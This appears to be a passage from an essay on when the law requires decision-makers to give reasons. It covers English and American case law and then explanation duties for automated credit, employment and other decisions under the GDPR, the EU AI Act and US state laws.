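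Lord Mustill, who gave the main speech, concluded that the Home Secretary's refusal to give reasons was unfair. The length of his detention is the most important thing in a prisoner's life. An armed robber heard his lawyer argue about the sentence and heard the judge give reasons for it, but a murderer never saw the Home Secretary. The government argued that the prisoners could deduce the reasons from the facts of their crimes. Mustill replied that the Home Secretary often chose a different term from the one the judges had recommended, so he must have considered some further factor, which a prisoner could only guess.

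This argument did not depend on the four terms being odd. Mustill said that fairness required the same whether or not the Home Secretary had followed the judges' advice. He then reached the same result by a "more familiar route", arguing that without reasons a prisoner had almost no means of discovering an error that a court could correct. Only the second argument depends on the Home Secretary being capable of error.

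### An unexpectedly low award

Two years earlier, the Court of Appeal had required reasons for a decision with much less at stake. The Civil Service Appeal Board had found that a prison officer named Cunningham had been unfairly dismissed, and recommended that he get his job back. When his employer did not accept the recommendation, the Board awarded him £6,500, according to ICLR's index entry for *R v Civil Service Appeal Board, Ex parte Cunningham*, and refused to say how it had arrived at that sum. *Reasons*, a set of case notes from Oxford University Press, puts the award at less than half of what an industrial tribunal would have given him. As a prison officer, Cunningham could not go to a tribunal, and he could not appeal.

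The court's stated grounds were that the Board acted much like a court, that nobody could appeal against its awards, and that without reasons nobody could tell whether an award was lawful. These grounds would apply equally to an award that looked normal. The reading of *Cunningham* as a case about a surprisingly low award comes largely from a later judge, Stephen Sedley.

### The Institute of Dental Surgery

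Sedley gave that reading five weeks after *Doody*, in the High Court case *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993). In 1992 the body that funded British universities had rated research at the Institute, a college of the University of London, 2 on a five-point quality scale. The rating affected how much public money the Institute would receive, and the funding body gave no reasons for it.

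Sedley divided the cases in which fairness requires reasons into two classes. In the first, the nature and impact of the decision routinely require reasons, as when someone's liberty is at stake. In the second, something about the particular decision triggers the duty, and he gave *Cunningham* as an example. The Institute lost because its rating fell into neither class. Research funding was not as important an interest as liberty, and the rating was not "aberrant" enough to require an explanation.

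The two classes closely match significance and surprise, and under Sedley's scheme either one alone is enough to require reasons. The match is imperfect because Sedley's first class depends on the kind of interest at stake rather than on how much a person stands to lose, so a college might lose far more than £6,500 without qualifying.

Sedley's second class depends on what surprises a court, which may not be what surprises the person affected. He remarked that judges could easily compare Cunningham's award with a tribunal's but had no expertise in judging dental research. Awkwardly, this makes a body less likely to have to explain its decisions when outsiders find them harder to assess.

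The funding body also argued that nobody could break down a panel's collective view into reasons. The court replied that such claims could only "devalue the assessment process", according to Times Higher Education's *Judgement day for dentistry experts*. But a digest of the case, *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, reports that the court also said stating a group's reasons can be artificial.

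Two other cases show the boundary of the first class. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that a patient was entitled to know why a second doctor had agreed to give him antipsychotic drugs against his will, unless the reasons were likely to cause serious harm to health. In 1978, by contrast, a judge allowed the British Boxing Board of Control to refuse a man a manager's licence without saying why. He distinguished people who apply for something from people who stand to lose something they already have, because an applicant has no case against him to answer. Most refused borrowers would count as applicants, so they would not be entitled to reasons under this distinction.

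### Lower thresholds

Both thresholds have fallen since 1993, according to the legal scholar Mark Elliott's commentary *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (Public Law for Everyone, 2017). In *Oakley*, a council's planning committee approved a football stadium on Green Belt land, where policy normally forbids building, against the advice of its own planning officer and without giving reasons. The Court of Appeal held that the decision's conflict with published policy was enough to require reasons, although the only interest at stake was the residents' concern for the character of their surroundings. The judges did not think the decision aberrant, since councils often make such exceptions, and Elliott suggests that "suspect" now describes the second class better than "aberrant".

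Measuring surprise against a published policy lets a judge with no expertise in stadiums see that a decision departs from the plan. It also means that residents who had long expected their council to ignore the plan would have the same claim to reasons as residents who trusted it, unlike the loan applicant whose experience of bias made the refusal unsurprising to her.

Later in 2017 the UK Supreme Court approved *Oakley* in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, a dispute over a large housing scheme in protected countryside. It said the typical case requiring reasons is one where a council grants permission despite substantial public opposition, against its officers' advice and in a major departure from policy. These remarks were not strictly necessary to the decision, because environmental regulations already required reasons in that case. The court also refused to let the permission stand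 with reasons supplied afterwards. The council had not tried to formulate any in three years, and the court thought this perhaps showed how hard it would be to reconstruct them from the minutes.

The law usually requires reasons only for decisions that affect identifiable people. In *Hasan, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Trade* (2008), a Palestinian whose trees Israeli forces had destroyed asked the Court of Appeal to make the British government publish its reasons for licensing exports of military equipment to Israel and 19 other countries. The court refused. An exporter whose application fails gets written reasons, but the court would not recognise a duty to the public, partly because a parliamentary committee already examined the licences and could see sensitive information in private. The committee's role is close to Lazar's suggestion that those in power can sometimes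 explain themselves in confidence to elected representatives. The ruling also means that a decision may contribute to deaths abroad without creating a duty to give reasons that a court will enforce.

One of the judges in *Oakley* was "strongly attracted" to reversing the default, so that authorities would have to give reasons unless they could justify silence, but the default has not changed. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, ruled on the issue in *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024). According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, the judges again denied any general duty to give reasons but noted "strong momentum" towards openness.

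### The balancing test in American law

The United States has a general constitutional test for how much procedure the government must provide when it takes something away from a person. The Supreme Court set it out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), after George Eldridge challenged the ending of his disability benefits without a prior hearing. Judges have to weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
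- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

The Court did not turn this into arithmetic, but one can write the comparison as

private interest × reduction in the risk of error > burden on the government

The middle term combines two terms from the earlier formula for when an explanation is worthwhile: the probability of error and the probability that the explanation reveals the error.

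Eldridge lost because he could still have a hearing later, with back payment if he won, and because the Court thought that medical reports made mistakes fairly unlikely. The parties disagreed widely about the error rate. Officials reversed 58.6 per cent of the decisions that claimants had pursued to a hearing, but these reversals were only 3.3 per cent of all decisions. Suppose, with invented costs, that a year's wait does $3,000 of harm which back payment does not repair, and that a prior hearing costs $500 and catches every mistake. At an error rate of 3.3 per cent, a hearing prevents an average of $99 of harm, which is less than it costs, so the government need not hold it. At 58.6 per cent, it prevents $1,758 of harm, which is more than it costs. The true rate was probably somewhere in between, because the lower figure misses mistakes that nobody appealed against and the higher one comes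 from people with unusually good reason to appeal.

Eldridge had already received reasons, and the dispute was about whether he was also owed a hearing. The agency had written to him explaining why it proposed to stop his benefits and inviting him to respond, and the Court counted this practice among the safeguards against error. A letter costs much less than a hearing, so the test can require a letter even when it doesn't require a hearing.

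The test gives almost no weight to whether a particular decision is surprising. The Court wanted procedures to suit most cases rather than the rare exceptions, so the result depends on how often a type of decision goes wrong, and one baffling letter would not change it. American law deals with odd decisions through other rules.

### Sentences and changes of policy

Under 18 U.S.C. 3553(c), a federal judge must state her reasons for every sentence in open court, and stricter duties apply to certain sentences. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say the purpose of giving reasons is to let the defendant detect and challenge mistakes. They contrast sentencing with a ruling on whether to hold a hearing, which usually needs little or no explanation.

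The judge starts with official guidelines, which recommend a range for each combination of offence and criminal record. If that range is more than 24 months wide, she must also say why she chose a particular point within it. She would have to explain that choice for a range of 210 to 262 months, but not for one of 51 to 63 months. If she goes outside the range, she must give her specific reason and record it in writing.

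*Gall v. United States* (2007) concerned how fully a judge must explain a sentence that departs from the federal guidelines. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, left the drug ring after several months and later started a business. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months' probation. An appeals court thought that only extraordinary circumstances could justify such a large departure. The Supreme Court disagreed and refused to measure departures by a rigid formula. It upheld the sentence because the judge had explained it well, but called it "uncontroversial" that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. In sentencing, then, the significance of the decision is enough to require reasons, and larger departures from the guidelines require better ones.

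Government agencies have the heaviest duty to explain themselves when they adopt a policy. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an agency must give its reasons publicly at that point, but courts presume that its later individual decisions are correct unless someone produces evidence against them.

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court considered what explanation an agency owes when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television. It adopted a stricter policy in 2004 and later applied it to two awards shows broadcast by Fox. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Commission had explained the change adequately. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. It owes a more detailed explanation if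 its new factual findings contradict its earlier ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

The majority stressed that change alone does not trigger this extra duty. If two findings conflict and the facts have not changed, at least one is wrong. People who planned around the old rule also stand to lose more. *Fox* therefore supports the view that surprise matters mainly when it is evidence of a mistake.

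A suspicious pattern can create a duty to explain where there is normally none. Lawyers in American trials may reject a certain number of potential jurors without giving a reason. But since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor whose rejections appear to be based on race must offer a race-neutral reason. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that most people who allege discrimination must first produce some evidence that it was intentional, but that in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group can be enough to shift the burden of explanation to the decision-maker.

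### Why juries stay silent

Nobody can compel jurors to explain why they believed one witness and not another, even though their verdict may send a defendant to prison for life. By contrast, English judges and tribunals normally have to give reasons so that the losing side knows why it lost and can consider an appeal, according to a 2023 judgment quoted by Hill (2026) in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*.

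Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for not requiring jurors to explain their verdicts. Jurors who had to answer to the public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones. And if people could challenge jurors' reasoning, the courts would slow down and the public would lose confidence in trials.

The first justification rests on an internal factor, since jurors are ordinary people who go home to their neighbours afterwards, while judges have secure posts. This is a good argument against making jurors defend themselves by name, but a weaker one against a short unsigned statement. The second justification is harder to accept. If reasons would expose so many bad verdicts that confidence collapsed, that would normally be an argument for giving them. A more charitable version is that sound verdicts often rest on poorly stated reasons. New Law Journal quotes Lord Mansfield,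 an eighteenth-century Lord Chief Justice, advising a new colonial governor never to give reasons, because his judgment would probably be right and his reasons certainly wrong. Twelve jurors may also agree on a verdict for different reasons, so any single statement would be somewhat artificial.

Juries can say more, as practice in other countries shows. Since 1995, Spanish law has required juries to explain briefly why they found facts proved or not proved. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a jury need not give reasons, but held that the accused must be able to understand the verdict. Richard Taxquet could not, because the jury had convicted him of murder by answering a few questions that lacked detail. Judges can meet this requirement by putting precise questions to the jury or instructing it carefully on the law and evidence.

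American courts can also look into a jury's secret deliberations when there is strong reason to suspect racial bias. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), two jurors reported that a third had argued for conviction because the defendant was Mexican. Jurors normally cannot testify about their deliberations to overturn a verdict, but the Supreme Court held that judges must be able to consider such evidence.

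### Divorce and strict liability

American law no longer requires reasons for divorce, even though a divorce can change the lives of a spouse and children and come as a complete shock. Before 1969, a couple had to show that one of them had done something wrong, such as adultery or desertion. California then allowed divorce without proof of fault, and every other state eventually followed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute the change to new attitudes to privacy and autonomy, especially for women. Divorce was still as significant and surprising as before, so the law must have given more weight to a person's freedom to make a private decision without defending it. The old requirement was also a poor source of information, because couples who both wanted to part often invented a fault.

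Strict liability makes explanation irrelevant in another way. Someone who causes an injury must pay for it even if they acted reasonably. In American product liability law, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it, a person hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer chose the design. The aim is to make manufacturers, who have the expertise, responsible for testing their products. In practice, many courts ask whether a safer design was available, but the manufacturer's reasons for its choice do not excuse it.

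Strict liability therefore replaces one function of explanation, showing who should pay. It would not have helped Doody, who wanted to understand the decision and persuade the Home Secretary to change it.

### Recurring criteria and historical accidents

The criteria that recur most clearly are the significance of a decision and its departure from a benchmark. Where a serious personal interest is at stake, as with life prisoners and forced treatment, the law tends to require reasons in every case. Where the stakes are lower or more spread out, the duty tends to depend on a departure that an outsider can check, such as a low award or a breach of planning policy. The use of reasons to correct errors is nearly as common a theme and is the main link between *Doody*, *Cunningham* and the American rules.

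The term "incompleteness" hardly appears, but a similar idea underlies the rule about wide sentencing ranges. The more a guideline leaves open, the less a defendant can learn from reading it, and the more the judge has to explain. At the other extreme, the law allowed only life imprisonment for murder. Mustill therefore called the judge's task in sentencing a murderer "entirely mechanical", and the choice that needed explaining was the Home Secretary's.

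Other distinctions are hard to justify by any of these criteria. English councils had a general duty to give reasons for granting planning permission only from 2003 to 2013, under regulations, though new buildings mattered just as much to their neighbours before and after. When the government removed the duty, it argued that other documents usually made the reasons clear, which may be true but was presumably just as true in 2003. The Supreme Court said in *Dover* that the rules had "developed piecemeal and without any apparent pretence of overall coherence".

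The practice of withholding reasons that Doody challenged had a similar origin. When the penalty for murder was death, trial judges wrote privately to the Home Secretary about whether to spare the prisoner. Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder, but the private advice and the Home Secretary's discretion continued, so murderers were told less about their punishment than robbers were. Under legislation passed in 2003, judges set the minimum term themselves and must explain it in open court.

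## When the law requires explanations of automated decisions

English judges worked out case by case when officials must give reasons, but legislators who regulate software have mostly listed in advance the conditions that trigger a duty to explain. These conditions usually concern how seriously a decision affects someone, how large a part software played in it, and whether it went against the person. Laws combine these conditions differently, so an applicant who is refused a loan may be entitled to an explanation under one law but not another.

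### Refused credit in the United States

American credit law has the simplest rule for when an explanation is due. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant why, or tell her that she may ask. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. According to a Senate report of the time, giving reasons would deter discrimination, teach people where their credit was weak and let them correct mistakes.

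The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they denied credit, whether the loan was for a bicycle or a house and whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

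Even with a simple points system, a lender needs a method for identifying the principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 170.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, people who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
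|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Level of debt | 30 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Time in job | 20 | 32 | 12 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 45 | none | 50 | none |

If the lender gives two reasons, they will be debt and time in job under the first method, but payment history and time in job under the second. Either letter would be lawful, but the applicant would try to fix different things depending on which one they received. The choice is even harder with a neural network, where the contributions of the factors do not simply add up and the lender has to estimate them.

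The commentary also requires a lender to disclose the real reason for a refusal even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Its example is the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. Someone refused because of the fruit she buys would therefore learn that the fruit was the reason, but not why the lender counts it against applicants, which is what Selbst and Barocas think people most want to know.

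In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), the federal regulator in this field, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if that item did not accurately describe their reason.

On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the formal version of the May 2022 guidance, along with 66 other documents. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau's policy was to reissue lawful guidance only where that was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender still has to state its principal reasons, and neither text exempts a lender that cannot understand its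 own model. Lenders no longer have an official statement of that reading, and they may be less afraid that the Bureau will act on it.

### The Apple Card complaints

The duty to explain applies when an application is refused, but normally not when it is approved on disappointing terms. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said his limit was ten times his wife's, though they had no separate accounts. Hansson reported that customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. His wife's limit went up after his complaint spread.

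Both women had received a card, so neither could ask why she had been refused. Regulation B also treats an offer of substantially less credit than the applicant requested as an adverse action, but people who apply for a card usually don't request a particular limit. A cardholder who later asked for a higher limit and was refused would be entitled to reasons.

After an investigation, the New York State Department of Financial Services reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women in data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. For the decisions that had prompted complaints, the bank could cite lawful factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who share a budget may have quite different credit records, for instance if one holds a card account and the other is only an authorised user. The department did criticise the card's customer service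 and lack of transparency.

Given these findings, the couples' surprise was poor evidence of discrimination, but it did show that they misunderstood how lenders score married people. The bank already had its reasons on file and could have cleared this up in a few sentences. Instead, getting an answer took sixteen months and a public investigation. Investigators also determined whether women as a group fared worse than men with similar records, which no letter to one couple could have shown. They could not determine whether those records resulted from earlier unfairness.

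### Secret scores for teachers in Houston

The US Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure applies to public employers. The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a program called EVAAS, owned by the software company SAS. The program estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved in tests compared with the Texas average. It divided that estimate by its statistical uncertainty and sorted teachers into five bands, from well above average to well below. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept the equations and code secret, and the district did not check the results.

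The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith rejected most of their claims, partly because the Constitution lets a government use a blunt measure as long as it is rational. He allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial because a score could be wrong due to anything from a typing mistake to a bug in the code, and a teacher had no way to find out. The teachers' expert, who got limited access to the code, could not reproduce the scores.

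The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

Smith did not think the teachers could force SAS to publish its secrets. He reasoned that if secret scores were incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy was to stop basing such decisions on them. The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

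A statement of principal reasons, like those lenders send, would have helped these teachers little. "Your pupils improved less than we expected" is specific, but the teachers already knew that was the reason. They needed a way to test whether it was true. The case fits the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* well because a serious interest was at stake and nobody had measured the risk of error.

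### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article requires the decision to have gone against the person.

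For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that people had a right to general information about a system but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have since largely supported a right to an explanation of particular decisions.

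The December 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan based on her SCHUFA score. The agency told her the score and outlined its methods, but would not say which details it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. On SCHUFA's reading, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to an applicant, even though the bank that made the decision did not know how the score had been produced.

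The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. It does not specify how strongly a decision must rely on the software for the article to apply. If a bank's staff accepted a third of the applicants with poor scores, a court might reasonably decide either way.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

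An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declared itself satisfied even though the agency had told CK nothing more. A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

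The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. Even if its system is complex, the agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach her credit profile. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's non-binding press release, adds that she must also be able to understand how the agency used them.

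The Court did not require the agency to give her the algorithm. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet the requirement, because most people could not understand either one. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

As Huang and Grote point out, a counterfactual explanation can leave a mistake in the applicant's file hidden. Article 15 of the GDPR partly makes up for this by separately entitling her to a copy of her data. If she uses both rights, she can spot a wrong income on file, which she may miss if she asks only about the logic of the decision.

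Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where it would reveal a business secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company can therefore keep using the score, whereas Judge Smith in Houston protected the secret by questioning the score's use. The Court's approach probably suits credit better, since few lenders could do without scores, but it depends on the authority or court having the time and skill to examine them.

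The judgment does not discuss whether €10 a month is significant. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, without mentioning an amount, and the case proceeded on the assumption that the refusal CK received had such an effect.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's main gap is the decision that a person makes with substantial help from software. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of these. It entitles someone to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision, on these conditions:

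- The organisation using the system decided on the basis of its output.
- The system is a high-risk one in a field listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, creditworthiness, public benefits, policing or migration. Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 leaves it out.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
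- She considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on the person's own view, which is unusual. She does not have to prove the harm before she can ask.

The Article 86 right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so a person subject to a wholly automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR. For consumer loans, a directive due to apply from November 2026 entitles borrowers to an explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing. Article 86 therefore matters most for decisions such as hiring, where a manager reads a program's ranking and then decides for herself.

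The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The amendment, in force since July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

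The amendment does not appear to postpone Article 86. The Commission's proposal delayed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which began to apply in August 2026. But the right will probably be of little use before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the delayed part. A company could therefore argue that no such systems legally exist yet, though a court might answer that Annex III already lists them.

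Even if the court took that view, the duties on which the right depends would not yet apply. Chapter III requires developers to supply instructions for interpreting a system's output, and organisations using the system to keep logs and tell people that they are using it. Until those duties apply, a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used such a system, and the employer may have no record from which to answer her.

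### Colorado and California

Colorado is one of two American states with rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. It passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If software materially influences an adverse decision in one of these fields, the organisation has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct her data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

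The software's output counts as a material influence only if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The bill lists many things that don't count, including low-stakes routine decisions, advertising, product recommendations, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. This exempts film recommendations, as one might expect, but also the ranking of posts on a social network, which Lazar thinks the company should have to explain to the public. The exemption for fraud prevention is more doubtful where individuals are concerned, because a false alarm can cut someone off from her money.

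As the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes, the 2024 law would have required organisations to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the 2026 law does not. The Colorado Department of Law restored the requirement in the August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft required the reasons to be specific and, like Regulation B, did not accept an appeal to internal standards as a reason. A landlord who doubled a deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, say 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. An employer whose program rejected a job applicant because her file was incomplete would have to say what was missing.

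The draft allowed less specific reasons. "Health condition information" would be enough, although a patient could not learn from it which condition counted or whether the record of it was right. But the draft was very strict about opacity, and an organisation would be breaking the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why its software influenced an adverse decision. The Court of Justice took a similar position on complexity. In effect, both the draft and the Court stop organisations from using a system for these decisions unless they can extract its reasons.

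An October revision kept the requirement to give principal reasons, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Under the revision, if a manager sees a program's score or ranking and her decision matches it, the law will now presume that the program influenced her unless the employer shows otherwise. The department adopted final rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), and they presumably still require principal reasons.

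Colorado may not enforce any of this on schedule, because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on a motion by xAI to block it, and that xAI might not file one. Nobody else can enforce the law, because it gives individuals no right to sue.

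California set a higher threshold for automation and a lower one for outcomes. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) records the adoption of the state's rules, which cover only software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), to count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules do not apply to companies that employ such a person or to most small businesses, and they do not cover insurance or public benefits.

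Where the rules apply, a person can ask how the software processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used that output, whether or not the decision was in her favor. An earlier draft would have also required businesses to explain the system's logic in advance. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the final rules require this explanation only when someone asks.

### How well the triggers fit the criteria

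| Law | Significance | Automation | Must the outcome be adverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Any credit | Irrelevant | Yes |
| GDPR | Legal or similarly significant effect | Wholly automated, including a score on which others draw strongly | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Legal or similarly significant effect, in listed fields | Decision based on a high-risk system's output | Yes, in the person's own view |
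| Colorado | Listed fields, without low-stakes decisions | Output affects the outcome | Yes |
| California | Providing or denying listed services | No qualified human involved | No |

Suppose a loan officer looks at a program's score, reads the applicant's file carefully and refuses the loan. The refusal matters equally to the applicant whichever law applies, but the laws treat it differently. American credit law entitles her to reasons, and Colorado's law probably requires a notice as well. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would cover her if no other EU law did. The GDPR's right might not cover her unless the officer drew strongly on the score, and California's rules would not cover her.

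All five laws use significance as a criterion, but like Sedley they measure it by the kind of decision rather than the amount at stake. This lets a company tell beforehand whether it has to explain a decision. It also produces some odd results, since a €10 phone contract counts as significant but a feed that shapes what millions of people read does not.

None of the laws requires a decision to be surprising before it must be explained, for the practical reason that a lender cannot know what an applicant expected. Requiring an adverse outcome is a rough substitute, because people generally hope to get what they apply for. It is better than requiring surprise in one respect, because applicants who have learned to expect unfair refusals have the same right to reasons as those who trusted the bank. But it does not cover approvals on puzzling terms, as the Apple Card couples found.

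Colorado's law partly fills that gap. It defines an adverse outcome to include materially worse terms than "similarly situated consumers" receive, a benchmark an outsider can check, much like the published planning policy in *Oakley*. But the terms must also be likely to restrict the person's access to the service, so a low credit limit might still not count as adverse.

Incompleteness is nearly absent from these laws. Colorado's draft rule about missing information concerns gaps in one person's file, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim worried about gaps in what developers had told a system to aim for. The thresholds for automation may address those gaps indirectly. A loan officer can notice when a rule was not meant for the case in front of her, so it makes some sense to ask more of an organisation that has removed the officer. But automation fails as a proxy for incompleteness when the officer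 is present and simply follows the score. California's test for human involvement and Colorado's presumption are both meant to catch such cases.

Laws that require reasons for every refusal also cover cases that the earlier formula would exclude. In the small loan example, explaining an ordinary refusal was worth €5 and cost €20. If software can write the letter for €1, the duty becomes worthwhile, provided that the letter still exposes half of all mistakes. A letter that exposed only one in twenty would be worth 0.05 × 0.05 × €200 = €0.50, which is less than the €1 it costs. The value of a general duty therefore depends a good deal on whether the reasons are specific enough to expose mistakes.

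## Experiments on what makes people ask why

If a law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal, they don't have to guess which applicants want reasons. Psychologists have studied what makes people want reasons by recording which outcomes and facts lead them to ask why. These experiments can test whether surprise or some other feature makes people feel that something needs an explanation.

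### Bad outcomes and unexpected ones

The psychologist Bernard Weiner (1979) studied how people explain their successes and failures, and he listed when they ask why among the unknowns of his theory. Evidence at the time suggested that people look for causes more after a failure or rejection than after a success. He thought it plausible that they also do so more when an outcome is unexpected or personally important.

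Paul Wong and Bernard Weiner (1981), in *When People Ask "Why" Questions*, reported five experiments on what makes people ask why, some with imagined outcomes and some with real ones. Participants considered good or bad, expected or unexpected outcomes, such as exam results, and wrote down the questions that came to mind. They were most likely to ask about causes when the outcome was both bad and unexpected.

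Wong later described the kinds of questions people asked. Some were about causes, such as whether the exam was too difficult or the instructor a hard marker. Others were about what to do next, such as whether to talk to the instructor, and a few people asked whether a university degree was worth the trouble. An exam mark is a decision about the student, so a refused loan applicant might well ask similar questions. Vredenburgh bases a right to an explanation partly on the applicant's interest in what she can do next.

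Participants asked mostly about causes in themselves after failures and about outside causes after successes. This reverses the familiar tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. Wong and Weiner thought this pattern showed that looking for causes is useful, presumably because a student can change how hard she studies more easily than how the instructor marks. If loan applicants respond the same way, one who is refused may look for a fault in herself before wondering whether the bank made a mistake.

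People who are told to write down questions will write some, so the experiments can show that one kind of outcome prompts more "why" questions than another, but not how often anyone would ask without the instruction. When the outcomes were imagined, participants may also have written what they thought a sensible person would ask.

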